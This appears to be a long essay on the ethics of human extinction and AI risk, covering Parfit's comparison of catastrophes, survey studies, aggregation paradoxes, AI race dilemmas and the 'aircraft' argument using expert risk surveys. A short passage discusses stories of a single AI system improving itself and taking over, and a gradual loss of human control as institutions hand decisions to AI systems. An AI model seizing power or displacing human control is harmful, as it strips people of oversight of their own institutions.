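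Counting deaths supports the majority view. In a world of eight billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more, so the first difference is 99 times the second. Parfit disagreed because the survivors of the first war could rebuild. The Earth should stay habitable for perhaps a billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of human history may still be to come, and the second war would prevent it.

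He thought that people with quite different values could accept this. Those who want as much happiness as possible would count the happiness of everyone who could have lived. Others, who care more about science, art and moral progress, would regret that humanity's greatest achievements never happened.

The argument, written out in Norton's way, needs at least three premises: that the survivors of the first war would recover, that the future would be long and on the whole good, and that losing it matters in itself. On the figures above, losing that future has to be worse than 7.84 billion further deaths. This condition is easily met if future lives count fully, because Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future lives is more than a million for each person now alive.

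The third premise is the most disputed. On a person-affecting view, we judge outcomes by how they affect people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. People who never exist lose nothing, so the second war is worse mainly because it kills another 80 million people. Someone who holds this view can recognize the size of the future and still deny that it counts in the way Parfit thought it did.

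### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and had the smaller one kill 80% of people to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% of people dying, and everyone dying. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

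Other participants got a changed version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived. The table shows how many of the participants who gave the expected ranking agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater, as a share of that group.

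| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 students at Oxford and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Parfit correctly predicted the majority view. The American sample replicated every British result except the effect of sterility, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

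Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate deaths and neglect the long term. The reminder more than doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, which supports this conclusion. But it mentioned only considerations on his side, so some participants may have taken it as a hint about the expected answer. Even then, half of the British participants and most of the Americans disagreed with him. The version with a very good future guarantees both recovery and happiness, which are Parfit's premises. Its result shows that many people will accept his conclusion once they accept those premises, but not whether the premises are true.

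Of those who got the basic version, 24 of 99 students agreed with Parfit, compared with 50 of 257 people in the British sample. The students look more sympathetic to him when only those who answered the second question are counted, but that leaves out the third of students who did not give the expected ranking.

People who did better on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers were also more likely to agree with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people towards his view. That is possible, but people who do well on such tests may also differ in other ways that explain the correlation. The answers of the 71 people focused on existential risk don't establish it either, since people who already agreed with Parfit may have been more likely to take up the cause.

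In an earlier survey of 183 Americans, the same researchers asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the middle. Many people seem to have no firm opinion on this premise, which divides Parfit from his critics.

### Scheffler's last generation

Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to care about humanity's future that does not depend on adding up future lives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks you to imagine that you will live out a normal life but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In a second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile, so the people now alive will be the last.

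Scheffler conjectures that in either case people would lose interest in much of what they now value. There would be little point in starting a long search for a cancer treatment, and many people might stop caring about scholarship, political reform or even art. Yet we know that we and everyone we love will die, and most of us carry on. Scheffler concludes that our confidence in the value of what we do depends in some respects more on the existence of strangers not yet born than on our own survival.

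The infertility scenario is a good example of changing one detail. In the asteroid story, people might despair because their children will die violently. Infertility removes the violence and the early deaths, so if the despair remains, something else must explain it.

People who reject Parfit's third premise can still accept Scheffler's argument, because the loss falls on those who are alive now. His scenarios give us a reason to want humanity to continue, but they do not show that a billion years matter far more than a few thousand. A cancer researcher needs patients in the coming decades, and perhaps a tradition of medicine after that, but her work would not lose its point if humanity lasted only another ten thousand years.

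The main objection is that humanity will die out eventually anyway. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Viewers laugh because such a distant end is no reason to neglect homework. The philosopher Susan Wolf, whose comments appear in Scheffler's book, asked why an earlier end should make such a difference, and suggested that people in the doomsday scenario might have good reason to go on caring about their activities and one another.

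One reply is that many projects need a certain amount of time. Cancer research would lose most of its future patients if humanity went extinct next century, but would be as useful as ever if extinction were a billion years away. This reply works well for research and institution-building, but much less well for friendship or playing the piano, because they don't need future beneficiaries. The argument must also assume that the loss of interest would be reasonable. People can stop caring about things that are still worthwhile, as they often do in grief or depression, so a prediction about their feelings cannot establish what is valuable.

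### Order, wording and replication

All these arguments rely on judgements about cases, and psychologists have found that such judgements can change for bad reasons. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the first. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second, only 22% chose the first.

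In studies published in 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The dilemmas included the well-known cases about diverting or stopping a runaway trolley. The order also affected which general principles philosophers went on to endorse. The effects persisted even when philosophers were asked to reflect before answering, and even among those who specialised in ethics.

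This is a problem for anyone who treats a philosopher's reaction to a hard case as expert judgment. Parfit asks people to compare two large differences, and one could describe the same catastrophe as killing 80% of people or as sparing 20%. A small majority on such a question would be weak evidence if rewording the question could reverse it.

But some intuitions are more stable than others. Jennifer Wright found in 2010 that the order in which cases were presented affected people's judgements about unclear cases but had little effect on their judgements about clear ones, in which they were also more confident. It seems fairly clear that extinction would be worse than no catastrophe, but not how much worse one catastrophe would be than another.

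Florian Cova and many colleagues repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, which uses psychological methods to investigate intuitions, and reported in 2018 that about 70% replicated, compared with less than 40% in a similar project in psychology. However, some of the most striking early findings have replicated poorly. A 2001 study suggested that East Asian and Western students disagreed about standard cases of knowledge, but later researchers failed to reproduce the difference, and a larger study found similar judgements in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two researchers who think that irrelevant factors do influence many intuitions, but that general scepticism about using intuitions as evidence goes much too far.

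### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Intuitions can also fail to reflect the differences between large numbers. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

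Kahneman and others suggested this happens because people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and answer according to how they feel about that picture. If so, the number of birds hardly affects the answer.

Critics disputed how much the study showed. Exxon had funded the research after the Exxon Valdez spill, when it had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on environmental damage. The questionnaire also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so respondents who thought in percentages may have seen little difference between the three. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed other studies and found that most detected higher payments for larger benefits. People therefore sometimes take quantity into account, though the increase in payment may be far from proportionate.

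Insensitivity to numbers does not explain why most people disagreed with Parfit. Those who compared the outcomes by deaths got the arithmetic right, since 80% is four times 20%. The insensitivity could explain why they gave little weight to the future, because a billion years may feel much like a thousand. It is just as much a reason to doubt that a strong feeling of horror at extinction measures how much worse extinction is than a smaller disaster.

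More direct evidence about extinction comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's very highest priority, though they did not repeat Parfit's comparison. The median answer among Americans in one experiment was 20%. Among others who first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million, the median for extinction was 9.5%.

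The world has about 8,000 times as many people as that city. Someone who would give top priority to a 10% risk to the city, and who cared only about expected deaths, should give the same priority to a risk to humanity of about 1 in 80,000. People may reasonably care about other things too, so 9.5% is not simply a mistake. But asking one question beforehand halves the threshold, which makes it a poor basis for policy.

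Estimates of probability also changed. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a short course on multiplying the likelihood of an event by the size of its consequences. Those participants gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, compared with 12% among people who had not taken the course, even though the course was not about how likely extinction is.

The judgement that extinction would be bad is much steadier. In the 2019 survey, 78% of Americans said it would be bad. In the later studies, 69% of an American sample and 70% of a Chinese one said the same, even though they could also answer "neither good nor bad". People's views on how much priority to give to preventing extinction are less settled. In the same American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, but 71% set the likelihood of extinction required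 for that priority above their own estimate of the risk, so at least a third must have given both answers.

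## Whether humanity can be treated as if it were one person

Most people in the American survey agreed that society should put reducing the risk of extinction first, but society itself did not express an opinion. When people call humanity reckless, or say that it ought to be more careful, they speak as if it were one person with beliefs, wishes and the ability to choose. This is an inference across scales, from one person to humanity. Philosophers and economists have given good reasons for sometimes reasoning this way, and they have also found several ways it goes wrong.

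### Plato's city and soul

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates wants to know what makes a person just. He suggests looking at a just city first, as someone with poor eyesight might read large letters before trying the same words in small ones. He finds three classes in the city (rulers, soldiers and producers) and argues that the soul also has three parts (reason, spirit and appetite). He concludes that a city or a person is just when each part does its own work.

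Plato mostly reasons from the city to the person, while people who argue about AI usually reason from the person to humanity. The comparison needs support in either direction, and Socrates does not take it for granted. He says that if justice looks different in the individual, he and his companions will have to go back to the city and test their account again. He also argues separately that the soul has parts. A thirsty man may want to drink but hold himself back, and Socrates thinks an undivided thing could not do both at once.

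The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out a difficulty in 1973. Plato also suggests that a city gets its character from its citizens, so that a spirited city is one with spirited people. But most people in his just city are producers, who correspond to appetite in the soul. If the city is just because its people are, the producers must be just too, and it is hard to see how people ruled by appetite could be just.

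### Rules of choice that apply to any chooser

Decision theory offers a more modern reason for treating a group like a person. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out some conditions on preferences between gambles. The chooser must be able to compare any two options. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, which is called transitivity. And someone who prefers A to B must prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if the other 70% is the same in both gambles. With one more condition, which rules out infinitely large differences in value, they proved that the chooser acts as if maximising expected utility:

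EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the outcome xᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is a number for how strongly the chooser wants it.

The same reasoning applies to choosers that are not human beings. Suppose a shipping company prefers the northern route to the southern one, the southern one to the canal, and the canal to the northern route. It would pay a small fee for each switch and end up back on its original route with less money, just as a person with such preferences would. That is a reason to apply the same rules to governments, and perhaps to humanity.

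But the theorem assumes a chooser with complete and consistent preferences, and does not show that humanity has such preferences. It also does not specify how cautious the chooser should be, so one person's attitude to risk may not suit a population.

### Groups that act as agents

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups have beliefs and preferences of their own. They define an agent as something that represents how the world is, has aims for how it should be, and acts on those representations to achieve those aims. A small robot is an agent by this definition if it detects when a cylinder on a table has fallen over and sets it upright.

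A group agent is a group organised so that it can hold beliefs and aims and act on them as a unit. For example, a company can conclude from its sales figures that demand is falling, aim to stay profitable, and close a factory. Its board makes the decision and its managers carry it out. The people waiting at a bus stop are each agents, but they are not a group agent because they have no such structure for deciding and acting together.

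List and Pettit argue that a group's procedures can lead it to a view that most of its members reject, so "the company believes" is not always shorthand for what its directors believe.

This is a good argument for treating a well-run company as an agent, but humanity has no board or managers. The United Nations comes closest, but it has few ways to make its most powerful members comply. So a reader can accept everything List and Pettit say about companies and still deny that humanity is an agent.

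### The search for a theory that works at every scale

Some AI researchers want a single theory of agency for minds, companies and societies. Richard Ngo, in *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), suggests thinking of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete. Someone who wants both to sleep late and to go for a run has to settle the conflict, a little like a coalition government. If this is right, people and societies are more alike than they look, because a person is less unified than we usually suppose.

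Jan Kulveit has worked on the same problem. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he discusses active inference, a theory from neuroscience whose supporters, he says, claim to have a very general account of agency in living systems. In *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a dialogue with the AI model Claude, he considers systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its members as agents. He accepts Claude's contrast between a corporation and a random crowd. We can often predict what a corporation will do by asking what it wants and what it believes about its market. For a crowd, it works better to study how individuals behave and how crowds physically move.

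Kulveit thinks nobody yet has good mathematics for such systems. He wants a theory in which the things at every level are of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this test, because a contract is not an agent. He also wants the theory to be rich enough to describe real situations.

Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* lists Ngo's and Kulveit's work in a research area that it estimates has five to ten full-time-equivalent staff. The theory Ngo and Kulveit want does not exist yet, so nobody can use it to justify treating humanity as a person. Even a successful theory would not make every large group an agent, just as a theory of magnetism does not make wood magnetic.

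### What passes from the parts to the whole

The fallacy of composition is the mistake of concluding that a whole has some feature just because each of its parts has it. Bertrand Russell illustrated it in a 1948 radio debate by pointing out that every human being has a mother but the human race does not.

Saving is a less obvious example of how reasoning from one household to a whole country can fail. A household that spends less will have more money next year. But one household's spending is another's income, so if all households spend less at once, shops lose sales and dismiss staff, and households may end up with lower incomes and little extra saving.

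Some features do pass from parts to whole. If 500 bricks weigh two kilograms each, together they weigh a tonne. If every part of a country lies north of the equator, so does the country. We know these inferences are safe because we know how weights and locations combine.

The risk of human extinction can equal each person's risk of death or be far smaller. Suppose each of eight billion people has a 10% chance of dying this year. If the deaths are independent, about 800 million people will die, and the chance that everyone dies is 0.1 multiplied by itself eight billion times, which is practically zero. But if a single event has a 10% chance of killing everybody, the chance of extinction is 10%. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, so we cannot work out the risk to humanity from the risk to one person unless we know whether the deaths would have a common cause. We can infer a minimum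 risk to each person from the risk to humanity, because if there is a 10% chance that everyone now alive will be killed, each of them has at least a 10% chance of dying.

### Three consistent people and an inconsistent majority

People's beliefs can't be combined as simply as their body weights. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe must advise their government on whether to delay a powerful AI system. They agree that the government should delay it if AI is dangerous and a delay would help, and not otherwise.

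| | AI is dangerous | Delay would help | So delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the group think AI is dangerous, and most think delay would help, yet most reject delay, though nobody has reasoned badly. Ben thinks a delay would only let less careful countries catch up, and Chloe thinks more testing is useful but sees little danger. Philosophers call this kind of inconsistency the discursive dilemma.

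Individuals also contradict themselves, as some of the survey answers about extinction showed, but a person who notices a contradiction between her beliefs can ask which one is wrong. Anna, Ben and Chloe have nothing to correct, because each is already consistent.

If the committee votes only on the two reasons and draws the conclusion from the results, it will recommend delay, although two of its three members oppose it. List and Pettit have cases like this in mind when they say that a group's view can differ from its members' views. The committee could instead vote only on delay and reject it without agreeing on a reason. The outcome therefore depends on the procedure. The first procedure can also encourage dishonest voting, since Ben can prevent a delay by voting that AI is not dangerous, even though he thinks it is.

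In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are connected in this way, no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent opinions, gives every member equal influence and treats all questions alike. Real groups can give up one of these requirements, and they often don't face the problem. For example, if Ben and Chloe agreed on every question, the majority would be consistent.

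This example applies to the complaint that humanity knows AI is dangerous and does nothing about it. Most people may believe in the danger, and most may believe that some remedy would work, but the two majorities may not be the same people.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Preferences can cause similar trouble. Three other people rank three policies for building a superintelligent system:

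| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Build now | Wait | Never build |
| Elena | Wait | Never build | Build now |
| Farid | Never build | Build now | Wait |

Dev wants the benefits soon. Elena wants to wait until researchers can show that the system is safe, but she would rather do without it than take the risk today. Farid opposes building it at all, but if it will be built anyway, he would prefer that it happen now, because he fears that faster computers would later make the jump in ability more sudden.

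Dev and Farid prefer building now to waiting. Dev and Elena prefer waiting to never building. Elena and Farid prefer never building to building now. Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

The rules of expected utility require transitive preferences, which each of the three people has but the majority lacks. The question of what humanity wants may then have no answer. The result can depend on who arranges the votes, because here the policy left out of the first vote always wins the second. If the first vote is between building now and waiting, building now wins and then loses to never building. If the first vote is between waiting and never building, waiting wins and then loses to building now.

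Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no voting rule always produces a consistent group ranking if it follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and lets no one person dictate the result.

But cycles need not be common. If every possible ranking is equally likely, three voters produce a cycle in only about 6% of cases, and a very large number of voters in about 9%. Cycles disappear if people see the options as points on a line and always prefer those nearer their favourite. Waiting lies between building now and never building, so Farid breaks this pattern by ranking it last. Surveys could show whether many people think like Farid.

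### A race that neither side wants

People may also agree on which outcome is best and still not get it. Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to finish a powerful AI system. Each can test its system for another year or release it early. The numbers show how good each result is for the companies.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 60 each | A gets 20, B gets 80 |
| A rushes | A gets 80, B gets 20 | 40 each |

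If B tests, A gets 80 by rushing and 60 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 40 by rushing and 20 by testing. Rushing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So they both rush and get 40 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If one person owned both of the AI companies in a race, that person would have both systems tested. So it is misleading to explain the race by calling humanity impatient, as if it were one person. Telling an impatient person to think about the consequences might help, but these companies have already thought about them. They need an agreement that lets each check that the other is complying, or a law that changes what they gain by rushing.

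Whether a race in AI is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how dangerous the competitors believe AI to be. Suppose a rushed system is so dangerous that even the company that gets ahead can expect only 50 instead of 80. Each company then does best to test if the other tests, but still does best to rush if the other rushes. Both will test if each trusts the other to do so. A company that sees little danger, however, may rush even when its rival would gladly have waited.

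### Experiments with groups and individuals

Psychologists have often used the prisoner's dilemma to compare groups with individuals. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) combined 130 comparisons and found that groups generally competed more with each other than individuals did. The difference was larger when group members decided jointly, when participants could talk freely, and when their interests conflicted severely. It was smaller when the experimenter made the opponent respond in kind.

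Groups compete with each other more than individuals do, and talking widens the difference. According to Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, talking greatly reduces competition between individuals but reduces it less between groups, because groups distrust each other's promises.

The size of the difference between groups and individuals varies. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, gave 398 students in Southampton a single choice for a small reward. Among students who faced the payoffs in the table above, 69% of those who believed they belonged to a group competed, compared with 43% of those acting for themselves. Other students played versions in which one side had more power. Across all versions, the figures were 74% and 63%. Of the players with more power, 80% competed, compared with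 65% of those with less.

The researchers told each student that she belonged to a group of about ten that would choose by majority vote, but the groups never met and the researchers did not count the votes. If students compete more without any discussion, discussion cannot be the only thing that makes groups more selfish. VoxEU describes a common assumption that it has this effect because members help one another find the most profitable strategy. The evidence is limited because most of the participants were young women, they played only once, and the overall difference was barely statistically significant.

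How competitively groups behave also seems to depend on who finds out about their decisions. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, had 236 female students talk to an opponent by video before choosing. Among those who expected to discuss their choice afterwards with the others on their own side of the room, the rate of competitive choices was 50% for group members and 14% for individuals. When choices were anonymous, the rates were 26% and 17%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In contrast, *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (1995) reports that group members competed less when they expected the other group to learn how they had voted. If the same holds for negotiations over AI, officials who answer only to their own government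 may be less cooperative than officials whose decisions the other side can see.

Economists often describe the behaviour of groups more favourably. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012), a review of mostly laboratory experiments, concludes that groups come closer than individuals to the choices predicted by standard game theory. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is 33. If everyone works this out, the best choice is 22, and so on down to zero. Kugler and colleagues report that groups and individuals start with similar numbers, but groups move towards zero faster in later rounds. *The decision maker matters* (Kocher and Sutter, 2005) concludes from such an experiment that groups are not smarter as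 such, but learn faster.

Groups also make fewer mistakes on the "Linda problem", which describes a woman with a history of political activism and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?* (2012), early research found that 85% of individuals got this wrong, and the error rate fell when people answered in pairs or threes.

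However, being more rational in the economists' sense can leave everyone worse off. In the trust game, one player decides how much money to send to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. A purely selfish second player returns nothing, so a selfish first player who expects this sends nothing, and both lose the chance to share the tripled money. Groups generally send and return less than individuals.

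Groups do not always reason better than individuals. Kugler and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups were more likely than individuals to put further money into a failing project. Results on auctions are mixed, and it is unclear whether groups take more or fewer risks than individuals. *Effort and Performance* found that groups whose members shared the rewards and could communicate did as well as their best member would have done alone, but this does not show that a group can act as a collective mind wiser than any of its members.

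Kugler and colleagues describe an experiment that is particularly relevant to whether humanity can be treated as one person. In it, groups were less short-sighted than individuals when they had a resource to themselves, but more competitive when several users drew on the same resource. In another experiment, a single member who wanted to compete led the whole group to compete in more than half of the cases.

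Nearly all of these groups were small, and their members shared the same payoffs. Humanity has billions of members whose interests conflict, and it does not compete with another group. The experiments are therefore better evidence about companies or governments in a race than about humanity as a whole. But we cannot infer how likely a government is to take a serious risk from experiments in which students play for a few pounds.

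### Picturing a process as one individual

People can also make the reverse error and imagine that a single actor carries out a process that involves many. In *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios*, Magnus Vinding suggests two reasons why people may be more convinced than they should be by stories in which one AI system improves itself very quickly and takes over.

The first reason comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that our ancestors lived in egalitarian bands and joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. If he is right, our minds may be especially alert to a single upstart seizing power. The second reason is a habit, stronger in Western countries, of crediting inventions to lone geniuses. Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, argues that most innovation comes from many small contributions, and that several people often invent the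 same thing at about the same time.

Vinding says these biases are a reason to re-examine the takeover stories with somewhat more scepticism, but do not refute them. That seems right, because a belief's origin does not determine whether it is true. An inherited alarm about upstarts may sometimes be correct, since individuals have seized power many times. Innovation may also work differently among AI systems, because human inventors learn from one another slowly, whereas many copies of one system might share what they learn almost immediately.

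His suggestion is still useful because it draws attention to disasters that nobody intends. Suppose companies and ministries gradually hand over their decisions to many different AI systems because each organization fears falling behind the others. People could lose control of their institutions even though no system had tried to take it. Someone watching only for a tyrannical machine could easily miss this.

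### One person's loss and another's gain

Even a group with consistent beliefs, one ranking of its options and someone to carry out its decisions faces the moral question of whether some members should suffer so that others benefit. A single person who has a tooth filled does not face this question, because she puts up with some pain to spare herself worse pain later.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected that utilitarians reason about society as if all its members were one person. He wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Suppose a policy takes 10 units of well-being from Maria and gives Tom and Lucy 6 each. The total rises by 2, but Maria gets none of the gain. The objection that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss is known as the separateness of persons.

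Faster AI development might bring cures in time for people who are ill now, while exposing healthy children to more danger. Even if the total gains are larger than the losses, that does not compensate the children.

John Harsanyi had argued in 1955 that a kind of adding-up follows from assumptions that many people would accept. He assumed that each person's preferences follow the rules of expected utility, and that society's preferences do so too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two options, society is indifferent as well. He proved that the value of an outcome for society must then be a weighted sum of its value for each person:

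W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the utility of person i and aᵢ is the weight society gives it. The theorem does not require the weights to be equal. To justify equal weights, Harsanyi asked us to imagine choosing between societies when we have an equal chance of being anyone in the one we choose, and argued that we would choose the one with the highest average utility. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he denied that they could assign probabilities to their position and thought they would give priority to the worst-off.

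This is a serious reply to Rawls, because Harsanyi starts with separate people, each with their own preferences. His assumption most open to criticism is that society should follow the same rules for gambles as an individual. Peter Diamond objected to it in 1967, and we can illustrate his objection with two equally ill patients, Paul and Rosa, who would each gain 1 from a single dose of medicine. Giving the dose straight to Paul produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives each of them an expected gain of ½, so the total is again 1. With equal weights, society must be indifferent between the two options, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can say that unfair treatment is itself a loss to Rosa and belongs in the sum. That may be true, but then we have to decide what is fair before we can add up the gains and losses.

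Another problem is that Harsanyi's result assumes people share the same probabilities, but informed people's estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously. Two voters might both support deploying a new AI system. One expects it to replace most jobs and would be delighted if it did, while the other expects it to leave jobs alone and would be horrified if it didn't. They agree only because they disagree about both the facts and the goal, so their agreement is weak evidence that deploying the system would be good for them.

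A decision to risk extinction can be unfair even though extinction would leave no survivors to benefit from other people's deaths. Everyone faces the same danger, but some people may gain a great deal if all goes well while others gain very little.

### When the step from person to humanity is sound

An argument from one person to humanity can avoid these problems if it meets the conditions that its conclusion requires:

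1. The reason behind the judgement about the person also applies to humanity. A vivid resemblance is not enough.
2. If the argument carries over a number, such as a probability of death, we know how that number combines across people.
3. If the conclusion is that humanity believes or wants something, nearly everyone agrees on it, or people have a procedure that gives a consistent answer and good reason to accept that procedure.
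4. If the conclusion is that humanity should act, some person, institution or enforceable agreement could bring the action about.
5. If some people would lose so that others can gain, a separate argument shows why this is acceptable. For example, the losers may have consented or received compensation.

Someone who says only that extinction would be irreversible for humanity, as death is for a person, mainly needs the first condition to hold. She does not have to show that humanity has a mind or that anyone can prevent its extinction.

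A practical conclusion about one person can also apply to humanity. A man who keeps all his family photographs on one laptop should keep copies elsewhere, and humanity should store the seeds of its food crops in more than one place, because one fire or flood can destroy everything kept in a single place. A few countries can pay for the extra seed stores and hardly anyone loses by it, so the argument does not have to assume that humanity thinks or chooses as one person.

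An entrepreneur is free to stake all her savings on a business she believes in, because the savings are hers and she has decided to risk them. Someone might argue by analogy that humanity is free to stake its future on superintelligence, but if a few companies or governments took that gamble, they would be risking the lives of billions of people who had not agreed to it.

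## The aircraft passenger and Russian roulette

The best-known version of the aircraft question comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. Their New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), asks readers to imagine boarding an aircraft when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone aboard, and then asks, "Would you still board?" They cite a survey in which half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. They write that technology companies are racing to put all of humanity on that plane. When Raskin put the question to the newsreader Lester Holt in the interview *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, Holt immediately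 answered, "Leave me at the gate!"

Other writers compare AI development to Russian roulette, in which a player loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his own head and pulls the trigger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has accused AI companies of playing it with everyone's lives. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, has also called the present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argue that building superintelligence is riskier than the game. A player with a six-chamber revolver has about a 17% chance of dying, while Yampolskiy puts the risk from AI at 99%.

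We can write out the aircraft argument as follows:

1. If half the engineers who built an aircraft say it has at least a 10% chance of crashing, a sensible person will not board it.
2. Half of AI experts say that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something comparable.
3. The AI experts' figures deserve about as much trust as the engineers'.
4. Humanity can refuse, as the passenger can, and would lose as little by refusing.
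5. So humanity should not go ahead.

Harari and his co-authors draw a milder conclusion, that we should move at whatever speed lets us get this right. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but the other three need checking.

### The survey behind the question

The figures come from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by the research group AI Impacts, which contacted about 4,271 people who had published at one of two large machine learning conferences in 2021. The group received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. Three of the survey's questions concerned outcomes as bad as extinction. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, by Mathias Sundin of the news site Warp News, reports how many people answered each one.

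| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 149 | 5% | – |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes the same | 162 | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 48% |

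The essay's claim that half gave at least 10% fits the second question, but 162 people answered that question, not 700. In the television interview, Holt said that "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is a fair description of the answers to the third question.

The second question should not have a higher answer than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be due to chance, or to the kind of mistake people make in the Linda problem, where a more detailed story seems more likely. It adds in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the true median is probably close to the dividing line between 5% and 10%. People tend to give round numbers, so a few different respondents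 could move the median between 5% and 10%.

Sundin objects that 162 answers from 4,271 people amount to a response rate of 4%. Katja Grace, who led the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team put most questions to only a random share of respondents so that it could ask more questions. In the similar 2023 survey, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The 4% figure is therefore misleading, and the response rate to worry about is 17%. But 162 is still a small sample. Even if everyone contacted had been equally likely to answer, the true share giving at least 10% could easily be anywhere from 42% to 58%.

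A more serious worry is that people who fear AI may be more willing to reply. This kind of self-selection can make a large difference. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave an average estimate of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, in which researchers averaged 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes part of the gap to who chose to attend.

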